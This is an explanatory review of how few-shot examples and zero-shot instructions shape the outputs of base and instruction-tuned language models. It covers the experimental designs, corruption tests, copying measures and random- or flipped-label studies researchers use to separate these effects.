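# How examples and instructions in a prompt shape the output of base and instruction-tuned language models

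## Two ways to specify a task, and two kinds of model

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. The text a user supplies is the prompt. A prompt can specify a task with examples, which are sample inputs paired with their outputs, or with an instruction, which describes the task or the desired output in words. How well each works depends on the model's training. A base model is trained only to predict the next piece of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and answer users. The models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants are instruction-tuned.

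The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words, drawn from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 200,000. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability that depends on all the tokens so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Model Alignment, Prompting, and In-Context Learning*, write this probability as P(wᵢ | w<ᵢ). A sampling procedure then picks one token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the procedure picks an end-of-text token or the output reaches a length limit. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

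Training has already fixed the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, and a prompt doesn't change them. A prompt affects the output only because the probabilities of later tokens depend on earlier ones. This is true of both examples and instructions. An instruction has no special control over the network, and it works to the extent that it makes the wanted answer probable.

### One task, written two ways

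Take the task of naming a country's capital. With examples, the prompt might be:

```
France: Paris
Japan: Tokyo
Peru: Lima
Egypt:
```

With an instruction, it might be:

```
Map a country to its capital city.
Egypt:
```

A "shot" is an example, so the list of pairs is a few-shot prompt and the bare instruction is a zero-shot prompt. The terms became common after Brown, Mann and colleagues used them in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Their few-shot prompts held as many examples as would fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. They used the term "in-context learning" for a model's general ability to adapt to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights.

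The examples show the form of the answer, which is one name after a colon with no sentence around it, but they never state the rule. Paris, Tokyo and Lima are also the largest cities in their countries, so the list fits "largest city" as well as "capital". Only a country such as Australia, whose capital is not its largest city, would distinguish the two. The instruction states the rule but not the form, so "Cairo", "The capital of Egypt is Cairo" and a paragraph about Cairo all comply with it. Brown and colleagues noticed that people face the same difficulty, since someone who hears only "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what the table should contain.

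A base model may not respond to an instruction with an answer at all. Its training text contains instructions, but often in worksheets, exam papers and collections of writing prompts, where one instruction follows another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed several examples from GPT-3. Given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story requests. Asked what a list does in a piece of code, it produced four lettered options, as in a quiz, although it did answer the question in about half of repeated runs. Asked why one should eat socks after meditating, it produced further questions about socks. The researchers picked these prompts to show the contrast between the two kinds of model, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common the failure was.

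Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, explained why this happens. The model's probabilities cover the ways any person might continue the prompt, in any document where it could plausibly appear, rather than how one particular person would continue it. After "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, the most common failure was a second French sentence, because nothing in the prompt ruled out a longer French passage. Adding a line break after the sentence, the wording "this French sentence", or quotation marks helped, but each still allowed some other reading. Sometimes GPT-3 produced blanks or underscores, as if for a student to fill in.

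Several examples make most of these readings unlikely. Very few documents contain three country-capital pairs in identical format, then "Egypt:", and then something other than Cairo. Reynolds and McDonell make the general point that after many instances of a function, the most likely continuation is another instance, whereas after only one or two, a break in the pattern is less surprising. As a side effect, a base model will usually continue the list after "Cairo", so the user has to end the generation at the line break.

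### What post-training adds

Post-training is all the training a base model receives after pretraining. It changes which continuations are probable, and its usual stages use different kinds of data.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on pairs of instructions and good responses. A chat template marks where the user's text ends and the response begins, and the training minimises the average of −log p(response | instruction), so only errors on the response tokens count. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give an example of the intended effect in which a model prompted with "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" should no longer continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this stage, some of them written by hired labellers. The labellers' prompts included instructions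 with several worked examples, so these models practised both ways of specifying a task.

Fine-tuning on good responses gives a model no direct information about which of two passable responses is better. Preference optimisation adds this information through comparisons. Each training item holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues did this indirectly. They had labellers rank outputs, trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and then adjusted the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves.

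In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scorer grades them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer can be a reward model, as in the work of Ouyang and colleagues, where preference optimisation and reinforcement learning were one procedure. In recent systems it is often a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Programs can also check whether a response follows instructions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. When the team extended the reinforcement learning stage for their largest reasoning model, its score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

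A reasoning model is an instruction-tuned model further trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Olmo 3 family has a Think version, which does this, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The Think version was fine-tuned on roughly 2.3 million prompts with reasoning traces generated by other models, then went through preference and reinforcement stages. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a reasoning model's final answer depends on its own trace, which can run to thousands of tokens, as well as on the prompt. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the Instruct version also went through the fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer.

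### From few-shot prompts to plain requests

Few-shot prompting became standard because of GPT-3's results. Before GPT-3, good performance on a task generally required fine-tuning a model on thousands of labelled cases. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score matched or beat those of fine-tuned models working without reference documents. Larger models also tended to benefit more from examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks from the examples or recognising tasks from its training.

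Reynolds and McDonell argued that examples in a prompt often help a model recognize a task it can already do, which they called task location. Ten sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, so the examples in a translation prompt must mostly indicate which existing ability to use. If so, a better-worded prompt without examples should do about as well. They tested this on French-to-English translation, scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

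| Prompt for the larger GPT-3 model tested | Examples | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 format, rerun | 0 | 18.7 |
| Original GPT-3 format, rerun | 10 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels only | 0 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels only | 1 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels only | 10 | 33.4 |

A prompt with two labels and a colon beat ten examples in the original format, and adding ten examples to the labels gained almost nothing. Adding a single example lowered the score because its content leaked into the new translation, an early case of the copying problem. This is thin evidence for a general claim, since it covers only one language pair, and on the smaller model the labels alone scored 23.5 against 25.1 for the ten examples. None of Reynolds and McDonell's prompts matched the best published GPT-3 score for the larger size, 38.3 with 64 examples, though limits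 on OpenAI's service kept them from rerunning that condition. Their argument is also weaker for tasks that pre-training doesn't cover well, such as a new private labelling scheme, than for translation or naming capitals.

Instruction tuning then removed much of the need for careful wording. FLAN and T0 were fine-tuned on many existing language tasks rephrased as instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned models on requests from customers. Labellers preferred the output of their tuned model, InstructGPT, to that of a GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix meant to put it into an instruction-following mode. The examples in the prefix thus recovered part of the benefit of tuning, though a general-purpose prefix helps less than examples of the specific task. OpenAI's *Aligning language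 models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the tuned models were now the default for its customers. A plain request with no examples has since become the normal way to use a model, and often to test one. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran their whole chat evaluation of Olmo 3 zero-shot.

### A difference of degree

Base models do respond to instructions, as GPT-3's zero-shot scores already showed. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) defines in-context learning as any use of earlier text that improves later predictions. This includes matching a pronoun to its noun, following an instruction, playing a role, and inferring a function from examples. Few-shot prompting is then a narrow case, in which the useful information lies in a series of parallel pairs. An instruction carries its information differently, but the network learned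 to use both in the same way, by predicting text in which context mattered. Whether the two also share machinery inside the network, such as particular attention heads or function vectors, is a separate question.

Hewitt and colleagues measured how well a base model already matches responses to instructions. They gave a model an instruction and compared the probability of the matching response with that of a good response to a different instruction. The base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B gave the matching response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version did so 77.4% of the time. But when both models wrote freely, an automated judge preferred the base model's output in only 2.4% of comparisons. The base model could link instructions to responses, but it gave other continuations, such as more instructions, a higher probability than any good response.

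If that is right, raising the probability of response-like text in general should be enough to produce instruction following. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 1,030 responses with the instructions deleted, and its win rate against the instruction-tuned model rose to 43.3%, where 50% would mean equal quality. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes the same kind of experiment and reaches the same conclusion. Even without fine-tuning, the base model reached 24.4% with three handwritten rules that made it end sooner, discouraged repetition, and shifted the probabilities of fifteen tokens. Llama-2's pre-training text may have included instruction data, so Hewitt and colleagues repeated the response-only training on an early OLMo model whose makers had not deliberately added any. Its win rate was 43.7%.

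Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to treating the difference between base and instruction-tuned models as one of degree. They argue that a base model's training rewards plausible text, while instruction tuning rewards successful answers. Good textbooks contain wrong answers followed by an explanation of the mistake, so a base model that completes "Answer:" with a wrong option may be doing what its training favours. The objection is right about the training objectives, and it is compatible with the measurements of Hewitt and colleagues, which concern behaviour. But it affects how we should interpret failures. When a base model gives no capital after "Map a country to its capital city", we can't tell from the output alone whether it lacks the fact or was continuing a worksheet.

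The distinction between the two kinds of model has also changed. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pre-training and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that its data often include text in instruction format. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning traces in the midtraining of their base model, and its average score on base-model tests rose from 48.8 to 50.7. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe that adds records of models carrying out multi-step tasks. *FineInstructions* (2026) pre-trains a model from scratch using only synthetic instructions and answers.

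"Base model" therefore means something different in a paper from 2020 than in one from 2026. A recent base model may follow a bare instruction because learning to predict ordinary text was enough, or because its developers added thousands of answered instructions to the training data. Even if they didn't, the data may include web pages written by other models. For that reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) prefers OpenAI's older davinci-002, as a relatively clean base model, to the base versions of Llama and Mistral.

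## How the separate effects of examples, instructions and copying are measured

A few-shot prompt often contains an instruction as well as examples, so the model's score doesn't show which of them helped. The score also doesn't show whether the model worked out an answer or copied one from the prompt. Researchers have methods for both problems, but all of these methods can give misleading results.

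### The crossed design

Researchers separate the effects of examples and instructions by running the same test items with four prompts: the input alone, the input with an instruction, the input with examples, and the input with both. They do this for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
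|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 20% |
| Instruction only | 25% | 70% |
| Examples only | 60% | 68% |
| Both | 62% | 74% |

Examples add less when the instruction is present. For the base model, they add 50 points without the instruction (60 − 10) and 37 points with it (62 − 25). For the tuned model, they add 48 points without it (68 − 20) and only 4 with it (74 − 70). The drop means that the examples and the instruction provide some of the same information. The tuned model gets nearly all of that information from the instruction, so examples add little. The base model gets much less of it from the instruction, so most of the gain from examples remains.

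Examples raise the tuned model's score by 4 points when the prompt includes an instruction and by 48 when it doesn't, so the effect a researcher reports depends on which prompts they compare. The 4-point gain is usually more relevant to users, who nearly always write some kind of request.

A gain can also be small because the model was already close to the highest score it could reach. If a quarter of the test items are too hard for the model under any prompt, its accuracy can't rise much above 75%, and a gain of 4 points may be the largest possible.

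*InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested all four kinds of prompt on 13 open base models of 1.1 to 20 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and OPT families. Five of the nine tasks were classification, two were multiple choice and two were open question answering. The study compared seven ways of choosing an instruction, including giving none, using a generic line such as "Complete the following task:", writing one by hand and finding one by automatic search.

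Three of their metrics were zero-shot accuracy, few-shot accuracy, and few-shot accuracy on test inputs with misspellings and odd capitals. The other two measured how sensitive accuracy was to the choice and order of examples, using its standard deviation over 16 random choices and over 16 random orders. To average over models of very different ability, they used the relative gain, 100 × (x − μ) / μ, where x is a method's accuracy and μ is the mean accuracy of all the methods for the same model and task. A method that scores 66% where the mean is 60% has a relative gain of 10%.

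Handwritten instructions from a public collection did best on six of the nine tasks when the prompt had no examples. When the prompt had examples, leaving out the instruction did best on four tasks, more than any other method. Ajith and colleagues concluded that adding instructions to few-shot prompts usually hurts models of this size, but the evidence for harm is weak because every method came within 1.4% of the mean on seven of the nine tasks. Changing the examples affected accuracy more, with standard deviations of about 2 to 8 points depending on the task.

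Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, found the opposite. Adding a task instruction to four examples raised the average score of each of the ten models they tested, for instance from 38.3 to 40.9 for OPT-30B. The results probably differ because the two teams meant different things by "no instruction". The examples in *InstructEval* had field names such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", which partly describe the task. In Shivagunde and colleagues' examples-only condition, each example had just an input and a label. An examples-only score is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the prompt.

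### A design without an instruction-only prompt

Some questions need only part of the crossed design. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested whether models could reproduce a string of letters and digits, forwards or backwards. Copying was the correct behaviour in this task, and the string to copy was the new input. They used three templates, each with five solved examples. The examples-only template looks like this, shortened and with invented strings:

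```
k t b w q : k t b w q
D e n 4 x : D e n 4 x
p A z u 7 R m c o J :
```

The rule template adds one sentence before the examples: "The output is exactly the same sequence as the input." The hint template changes "The output" to "In every example the output", which makes the sentence an observation about the examples and less of a command. Comparing the rule template with the examples-only template shows the effect of stating a rule, while comparing it with the hint template shows whether the phrasing matters. The examples were five characters long and the test strings were 10 to 50, so a model couldn't score by repeating an example's answer.

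All three templates contain examples, so this design can't measure the gain from examples. In a companion task, models found the character to the right of a given character more reliably than the one to its left. The design helped rule out the words "left" and "right" in the instructions as the cause, because the difference remained when the prompt contained only examples.

### Corruption tests

Removing the examples from a prompt shortens it and takes away the answer format, the list of possible labels and the pairing of inputs with answers all at once. A corruption test damages one of these and keeps as much of the rest as possible.

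| Corruption | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Correct pairing of inputs and labels | Label set, label frequencies, format |
| Random labels from the task's own set | Correct pairing, label frequencies | Label set, format |
| Arbitrary new labels, used consistently | The ordinary meaning of the labels | Pairing, format |
| Unrelated sentences as inputs | Relevant inputs | Labels, format |
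| Unrelated instruction of equal length | The task description | Length, the look of an instruction |
| Random text in place of the examples | Everything the examples convey | Length |

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when the labels in the examples are shuffled, the model was using the pairing of inputs and labels. If it barely falls, as *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported for random labels, the benefit came mostly from something else in the examples. But these changes often leave some of the correct pairings in place. Shuffling two positive and two negative labels, for example, leaves two of the four correct on average. Shivagunde and colleagues avoided this by making every label wrong, but in a task with two labels, consistently wrong labels still follow a rule, the reverse of the correct one, that the model can learn.

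If a model scores about as well after the labels in its examples are shuffled, it may already know the task and not need the pairing of inputs with labels, or it may be unable to learn a pairing from a prompt. Arbitrary labels help to distinguish the two. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) replaced class names with arbitrary tokens, so that only a model that learned the pairing from the prompt could beat chance.

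When an experiment corrupts the examples in a prompt, the grading has to suit the kind of corruption. Shivagunde and colleagues replaced the labels with random words but still graded against the original labels, and the average score of Llama-2-70B fell from 64.5 to 1.2. A model that had learned to answer with the new words would also have scored close to zero, so the fall shows that the new labels had a large effect, but not that the model had failed to learn from the examples.

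The same team also replaced instructions with random words, keeping the number of tokens the same. If random words help as much as the real instruction, the benefit can't have come from its meaning. An unrelated but grammatical instruction is a closer match, since it still looks like an instruction, but a tuned model may obey it. If the model is told to translate a film review that it should have classified, it may produce a translation, and the lower score then reflects the wrong instruction as well as the missing right one.

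*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how far examples shifted a model's internal state at the point where it answers, then repeated the measurement with random text of the same length in place of the examples. This controlled for length, because the few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones. Random text alone produced 79% of the shift in Llama 3.3 70B, but 14% in IBM's Granite 8B. Without the control, the shift in Llama would have looked like a response to the examples' content. Ovcharov points out that random text also differs from examples in its syntax and mix of words, so replacing the examples removes more than their content. Researchers can also intervene directly on attention heads, the network components that move information between tokens.

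### Three measures of copying

Verbatim copying means reproducing words, values or labels from an example where the new input calls for something else. The simplest measure counts word sequences that the output shares with the prompt. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, slide a window of n tokens along the output and check whether each window also occurs in the prompt:

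Overlapₙ = matching windows / (m − n + 1)

Here m is the length of the output in tokens. The team studied reasoning models that copied from long documents, but the formula works equally well for examples. They used n = 3 to measure total reuse and n = 10 to find long passages that a model is unlikely to reproduce by chance. They also computed the overlap separately for the relevant and irrelevant parts of the prompt, since quoting relevant facts is often part of solving a problem. The equivalent in a few-shot prompt is to measure overlap with the examples separately from overlap with the new input.

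A related measure is the length of the longest span the two texts share. ROUGE-L, a common version, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. *CopyBench* (2024) applied it to models' reproduction of copyrighted books. Most outputs overlapped very little and a few overlapped heavily, so the benchmark reports the proportion of outputs above a threshold, because an average would hide the heavy copying.

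Measures of shared word sequences miss short copies. Suppose an example's answer is "The capital of Peru is Lima" and the model then writes "The capital of Egypt is Lima". One of the output's four three-word sequences, "The capital of", also occurs in the example, so the overlap is 25%. The correct answer, "The capital of Egypt is Cairo", also scores 25%, because the measure counts the sentence pattern, which the user wanted, but misses the copied city.

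A forced choice can detect this kind of error. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to two particular answers:

P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct))

A value of 0.5 means that the model finds them equally likely. The prompt has to be one in which copying and following the rule lead to different answers. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, achieved this with made-up words and endings. Here is a short prompt in the same style:

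```
small dak = dak-il
big rup = rup-or
one fesh = fesh-um
many tov = tov-nak
small one gan = gan-il-um
small many bem = bem-il-nak
big one zot = zot-or-um
big many lir =
```

The rule gives "lir-or-nak". Copying the last ending of the closest example, "big one", gives "lir-or-um". To check whether this example caused the copying, Yang and colleagues deleted its lines. In Pythia 1.4B, a small base model, the difference log p(correct) − log p(copied) rose from −2.08 to 1.12, so the model now preferred the correct form. Deleting two unrelated lines changed the difference by only 0.13. Adjusting for the candidates' different token counts changed P(copy) by no more than 0.01.

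P(copy) shows whether a model favours the copied answer or the correct one, but it ignores everything else the model might write. Measuring how often the model copies requires sampling its output. If the copied answer has a probability of 0.009 and the correct one 0.001, P(copy) is 0.9, although the model will almost always write something else. Pythia 410M, a smaller model in the same series, had a P(copy) of 0.91 but wrote the copied form on only 13% of prompts. On 56% of prompts, it stopped after one ending.

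Comparing the probabilities of two answers cancels out changes that affect both equally. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) relies on this in its study of small models that repeat a tool call immediately after it fails. Having the failed call in the context raises the probability of the correct call as well as that of a repeat, because the two calls usually differ by a single name or value. The study therefore computes the probability of a repeat within a fixed set of candidates, which includes the correct call and two other wrong ones.

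A third approach counts copies in the outputs. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models* records how often the model's answer equals the label of the most recent example. This count is hard to interpret because, with two equally common labels in random order, a perfect classifier would match the last example half the time. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) reports copying errors as a share of all errors. This excludes correct answers that happen to match, but the share can be high even when copying is rare. A model that makes only two errors, both of them copies, gets a share of 100%.

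The excess copy rate is the share of outputs that repeat a span from an example in the prompt, minus the share that would have repeated it without that example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 46 of 200 outputs (23%) repeat a six-word span from the example. The researcher then swaps in a different example, runs the same 200 inputs again, and finds the original span in 8 outputs (4%). The excess copy rate is 19 percentage points. In those 8 outputs, the span was a natural thing to write anyway, such as a stock opening. If we treat the two runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the excess is roughly 13 to 25 points.

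A baseline can also be computed without running the model again. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares each model response with the turn before it and then with an unrelated turn from another conversation. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) searches model-written papers for 8- and 13-word sequences from the source paper, excluding any that occur in the abstract, and uses a different source paper as the baseline. But an unrelated text usually has a different topic, which by itself reduces the number of phrases it shares with the output and can make the overlap above the baseline look too large. Rerunning the model with another example of the same task avoids this problem.

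Even when excess repetition is measured well, it includes repetition that the task calls for, such as a required heading. To measure copying errors, the researcher has to choose spans that would be wrong for the new input.

### What distorts the results

The sensitivity figures in *InstructEval* show that the choice and order of examples can change a score as much as the treatment under study. A result from a single set of examples may therefore reflect that set more than the effect of examples in general. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark in which models look for passages that could bias a news reader, draws its examples at random three times and averages the results. It also averages six zero-shot runs, because outputs varied between runs even at temperature 0, which is meant to make them repeatable. Without the repeated runs, ordinary variation could be mistaken for an effect of the examples.

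*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) uses five non-overlapping sets of examples and keeps the order within each set fixed. A second model, which also sees the examples and their verdicts, grades the answers. An example can therefore raise a score either by improving the answer or by making the grader more lenient. Keeping the examples out of the grader's prompt would separate these effects.

It is hard to choose a prompt template that compares base and tuned models fairly. Giving both the same text suits the base model better, while using separate templates changes the prompt along with the model. The main experiment in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds of model the same text to complete. Because this might have put the tuned models at a disadvantage, the researchers reran 21 tuned models with questions in each model's own chat template. Veitsman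 and colleagues had to tell their tuned models not to generate code, because otherwise the models wrote programs to solve the task. They also asked these models to put the answer between tags, so even their examples-only prompt for tuned models contained some instructions.

Many of these studies are small. Shivagunde and colleagues used 100 test items per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 4.6 points at 70% accuracy. That is too large to detect the 4-point gain in the invented table. Ovcharov describes Llama 3.3 70B as getting worse with examples on a news task, but the drop in accuracy from 58.3% to 55.9% was a difference of five items out of 204 and wasn't statistically significant.

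Comparing results item by item makes better use of a small sample and can reveal changes that averages hide. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight examples. Only 91 problems were wrong both times, so adding the examples changed the result on 183 problems, correcting 92 answers and making 91 others wrong.

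In the same study, Cheng and colleagues found a grading error that made examples seem more helpful than they were. Widely used scripts for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer. The prompt told models to put the answer in a box, and without examples they often did so in a way the scripts misread. The examples ended with "So the answer is" and a number, so models that imitated them produced output the scripts could read. When they corrected the script for the zero-shot prompt, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot scores.

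That first comparison was unfair because the few-shot scores still came from the old script. Later experiments used the corrected script throughout. Recent, stronger models still gained little or nothing from examples, while older, weaker ones such as Llama 2 7B gained clearly. The fault in the old script therefore explains the apparent benefit for strong models but not for weak ones.

In the invented table, suppose the tuned model answers 70% of items correctly with the instruction alone, but the grader rejects 15% of those correct answers because of their format. The recorded score is then 59.5%. If adding examples prevents these rejections, the recorded score rises to 74%, an apparent gain of 14.5 points, although the share of correct answers rose by only 4 points.

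A zero-shot score far below chance may reflect formatting failures as well as wrong answers. In Ovcharov's news task, Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples and 54.4% with them. Random guessing among the seven categories would score about 14%, so the zero-shot result suggests that many outputs didn't name a category in the expected form, though a strong preference for one rare category could also explain it. Ovcharov left two other models out of the averages because their outputs were in an invalid format. *BAIT* instead scores unreadable outputs as empty, which keeps the test items the same for every model but counts a formatting failure as a failure at the task.

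Reporting how often the output has the required format separately from how often the answer is correct, regardless of format, is clearer. If another program has to read the output, formatting failures matter and examples that prevent them are useful. But a sentence specifying the format might also prevent them, and a single accuracy score can't show whether it would.

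## What a model takes from examples

A prompt for sorting film reviews might contain sixteen reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label. The examples carry at least four kinds of information: the set of possible answers, the kind of input to expect, the format and length of the output, and the rule linking input to output, which here is that favourable reviews get "positive". An experiment in 2022 suggested that models used the rule least, even though it looks like the part that teaches the task.

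### Examples with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Sewon Min and colleagues gave models 16 examples and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's own set. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks such as detecting hate speech and 10 for multiple choice. They tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large with 774 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and scored each model's answers in two ways, so the paper lists 12 models. Direct scoring compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, while channel scoring compares the probabilities of the input given each label.

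Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the examples still usually did much better than no examples. Two of the models were also tested with every label wrong, on both kinds of task. In three of these four tests, the examples kept at least 92% of their benefit. In the fourth, GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points but stayed above its score without examples.

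Other changes to the examples did more damage.

| Change to the examples | What it removes | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's set | The rule | Down 0 to 5 points |
| Random labels, and unrelated news sentences as inputs | The rule and the kind of input | Down a further 3 to 16 points in most tests |
| Random English words as labels | The rule and the set of answers | Down a further 5 to 16 points with direct scoring, 0 to 2 with channel scoring |
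| Inputs alone or labels alone | The paired format | Close to or below the score without examples |

The set of answers mattered little under channel scoring because the model never has to produce a label. The pairing of inputs with labels mattered under both channel and direct scoring. One of the six models, MetaICL, is a GPT-2 that its developers trained further on prompts containing examples. With direct scoring, it kept 95% of the benefit in classification when the examples were unrelated sentences with random labels, provided a label followed each sentence. Random labels lowered MetaICL's performance by less than 1 point, so the further training seems to have made it rely even more on the examples' surface features.

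These are averages over familiar kinds of task, and some of the individual losses were large. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. Min and colleagues also warned that examples might not work for a task whose rule the model hadn't learned in pretraining.

### What accuracy hides

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the test with newer models and measured the probability of the correct label as well as accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 with correctly labelled examples and 0.57 with randomly labelled ones. Both answers count as right, so accuracy stays the same even though the model is much less certain. For Llama-2-70B on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct label by 0.51, equivalent to multiplying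 the probability by about 0.6. Wherever ordinary examples did better than guessing, random labels almost always made the predictions worse.

The loss also grew with the number of examples and tended to be larger in larger models. This helps explain the earlier result, since Min and colleagues mostly used 16 examples and tested only one model above 20 billion parameters.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in training. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who wrote each one. Every model except the small Falcon-7B-Instruct did better than chance. The successful models must have used the link between messages and names, because nothing else in the prompt could have shown which writing style belonged to which person.

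### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Random labels do little harm if examples only help the model locate a task it already knows, as Reynolds and McDonell argued they do. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call this task recognition and distinguish it from task learning, which means picking up a new link between inputs and labels. They measured recognition with random labels, which give the model no rule to learn. To measure learning, they used arbitrary symbols, such as 0 for negative and 1 for positive, in a prompt that didn't describe the task. They changed the assignment of symbols from one test item to the next so that a model couldn't rely on any association "0" might already have.

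One study tested GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion) on 16 classification datasets. When the examples in the prompt had random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as examples were added. With eight such examples, even the smallest GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance. When arbitrary symbols replaced the ordinary labels, accuracy started lower but rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with the symbols as with the ordinary labels.

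Pan and colleagues concede that success with symbols might be an advanced kind of recognition. A model could recognise that the reviews differ in sentiment, a distinction it already knew, and learn only which symbol stands for which. The private-message task is better evidence of learning, because the model had no existing category for either writer.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) used examples that contradicted what the models had already learned. They flipped every label, so that a favourable review, for example, was labelled "negative", but still scored the answers against the true labels. A model unaffected by the flip would keep its usual accuracy, while one that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score 0%. The prompts had 16 examples per label and covered six tasks with two labels each.

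The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt's examples to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels on roughly three-quarters of items. The accuracy of small models barely changed. No GPT-3 model fell clearly below 50%, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override a label's ordinary meaning.

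Kossen and colleagues disagree with both parts of this claim. In their tests, smaller models did respond to flipped labels, and large ones never became as certain with flipped labels as with ordinary ones. The large models' confidence levelled off, even when the examples filled the context window. Telling the models about the flip helped at first but made no difference with more examples. The two teams used different measures, and a model can move far towards the flipped labels without crossing the 50% threshold that Wei and colleagues looked for.

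Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. In a separate test, the models had to label lists of 16 numbers, and the correct labels depended on a formula that the prompt never stated. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat chance by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. No everyday category fits such lists, so it is hard to explain this result as the model recognizing a category it already knew.

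### What instruction tuning changed

PaLM also has an instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, in the same three sizes. Comparing the two isolates the effect of tuning better than comparing models from different families.

With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the tuned models did better than the untuned ones. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points and nearly matched PaLM-62B. With flipped labels, the tuned models were less likely to change their answers. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, so about 69% of its answers followed the flip, but no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning had strengthened the learning of new mappings, but had strengthened the use of a label's ordinary meaning more.

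The tuning data probably explains this. It included prompts with worked examples, which gave the model practice at inferring a mapping from a prompt. But its labels were ordinary words with their ordinary meanings, so a model that relied on those meanings would rarely have been wrong during tuning. We can be more confident that both effects occurred than that one was larger, because the two tests use different scales. The flipped-label test does show which effect prevailed when they conflicted.

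This resistance varies among tuned models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which Wei and colleagues list in the instruction-tuned InstructGPT family, followed flipped labels more than any PaLM model did.

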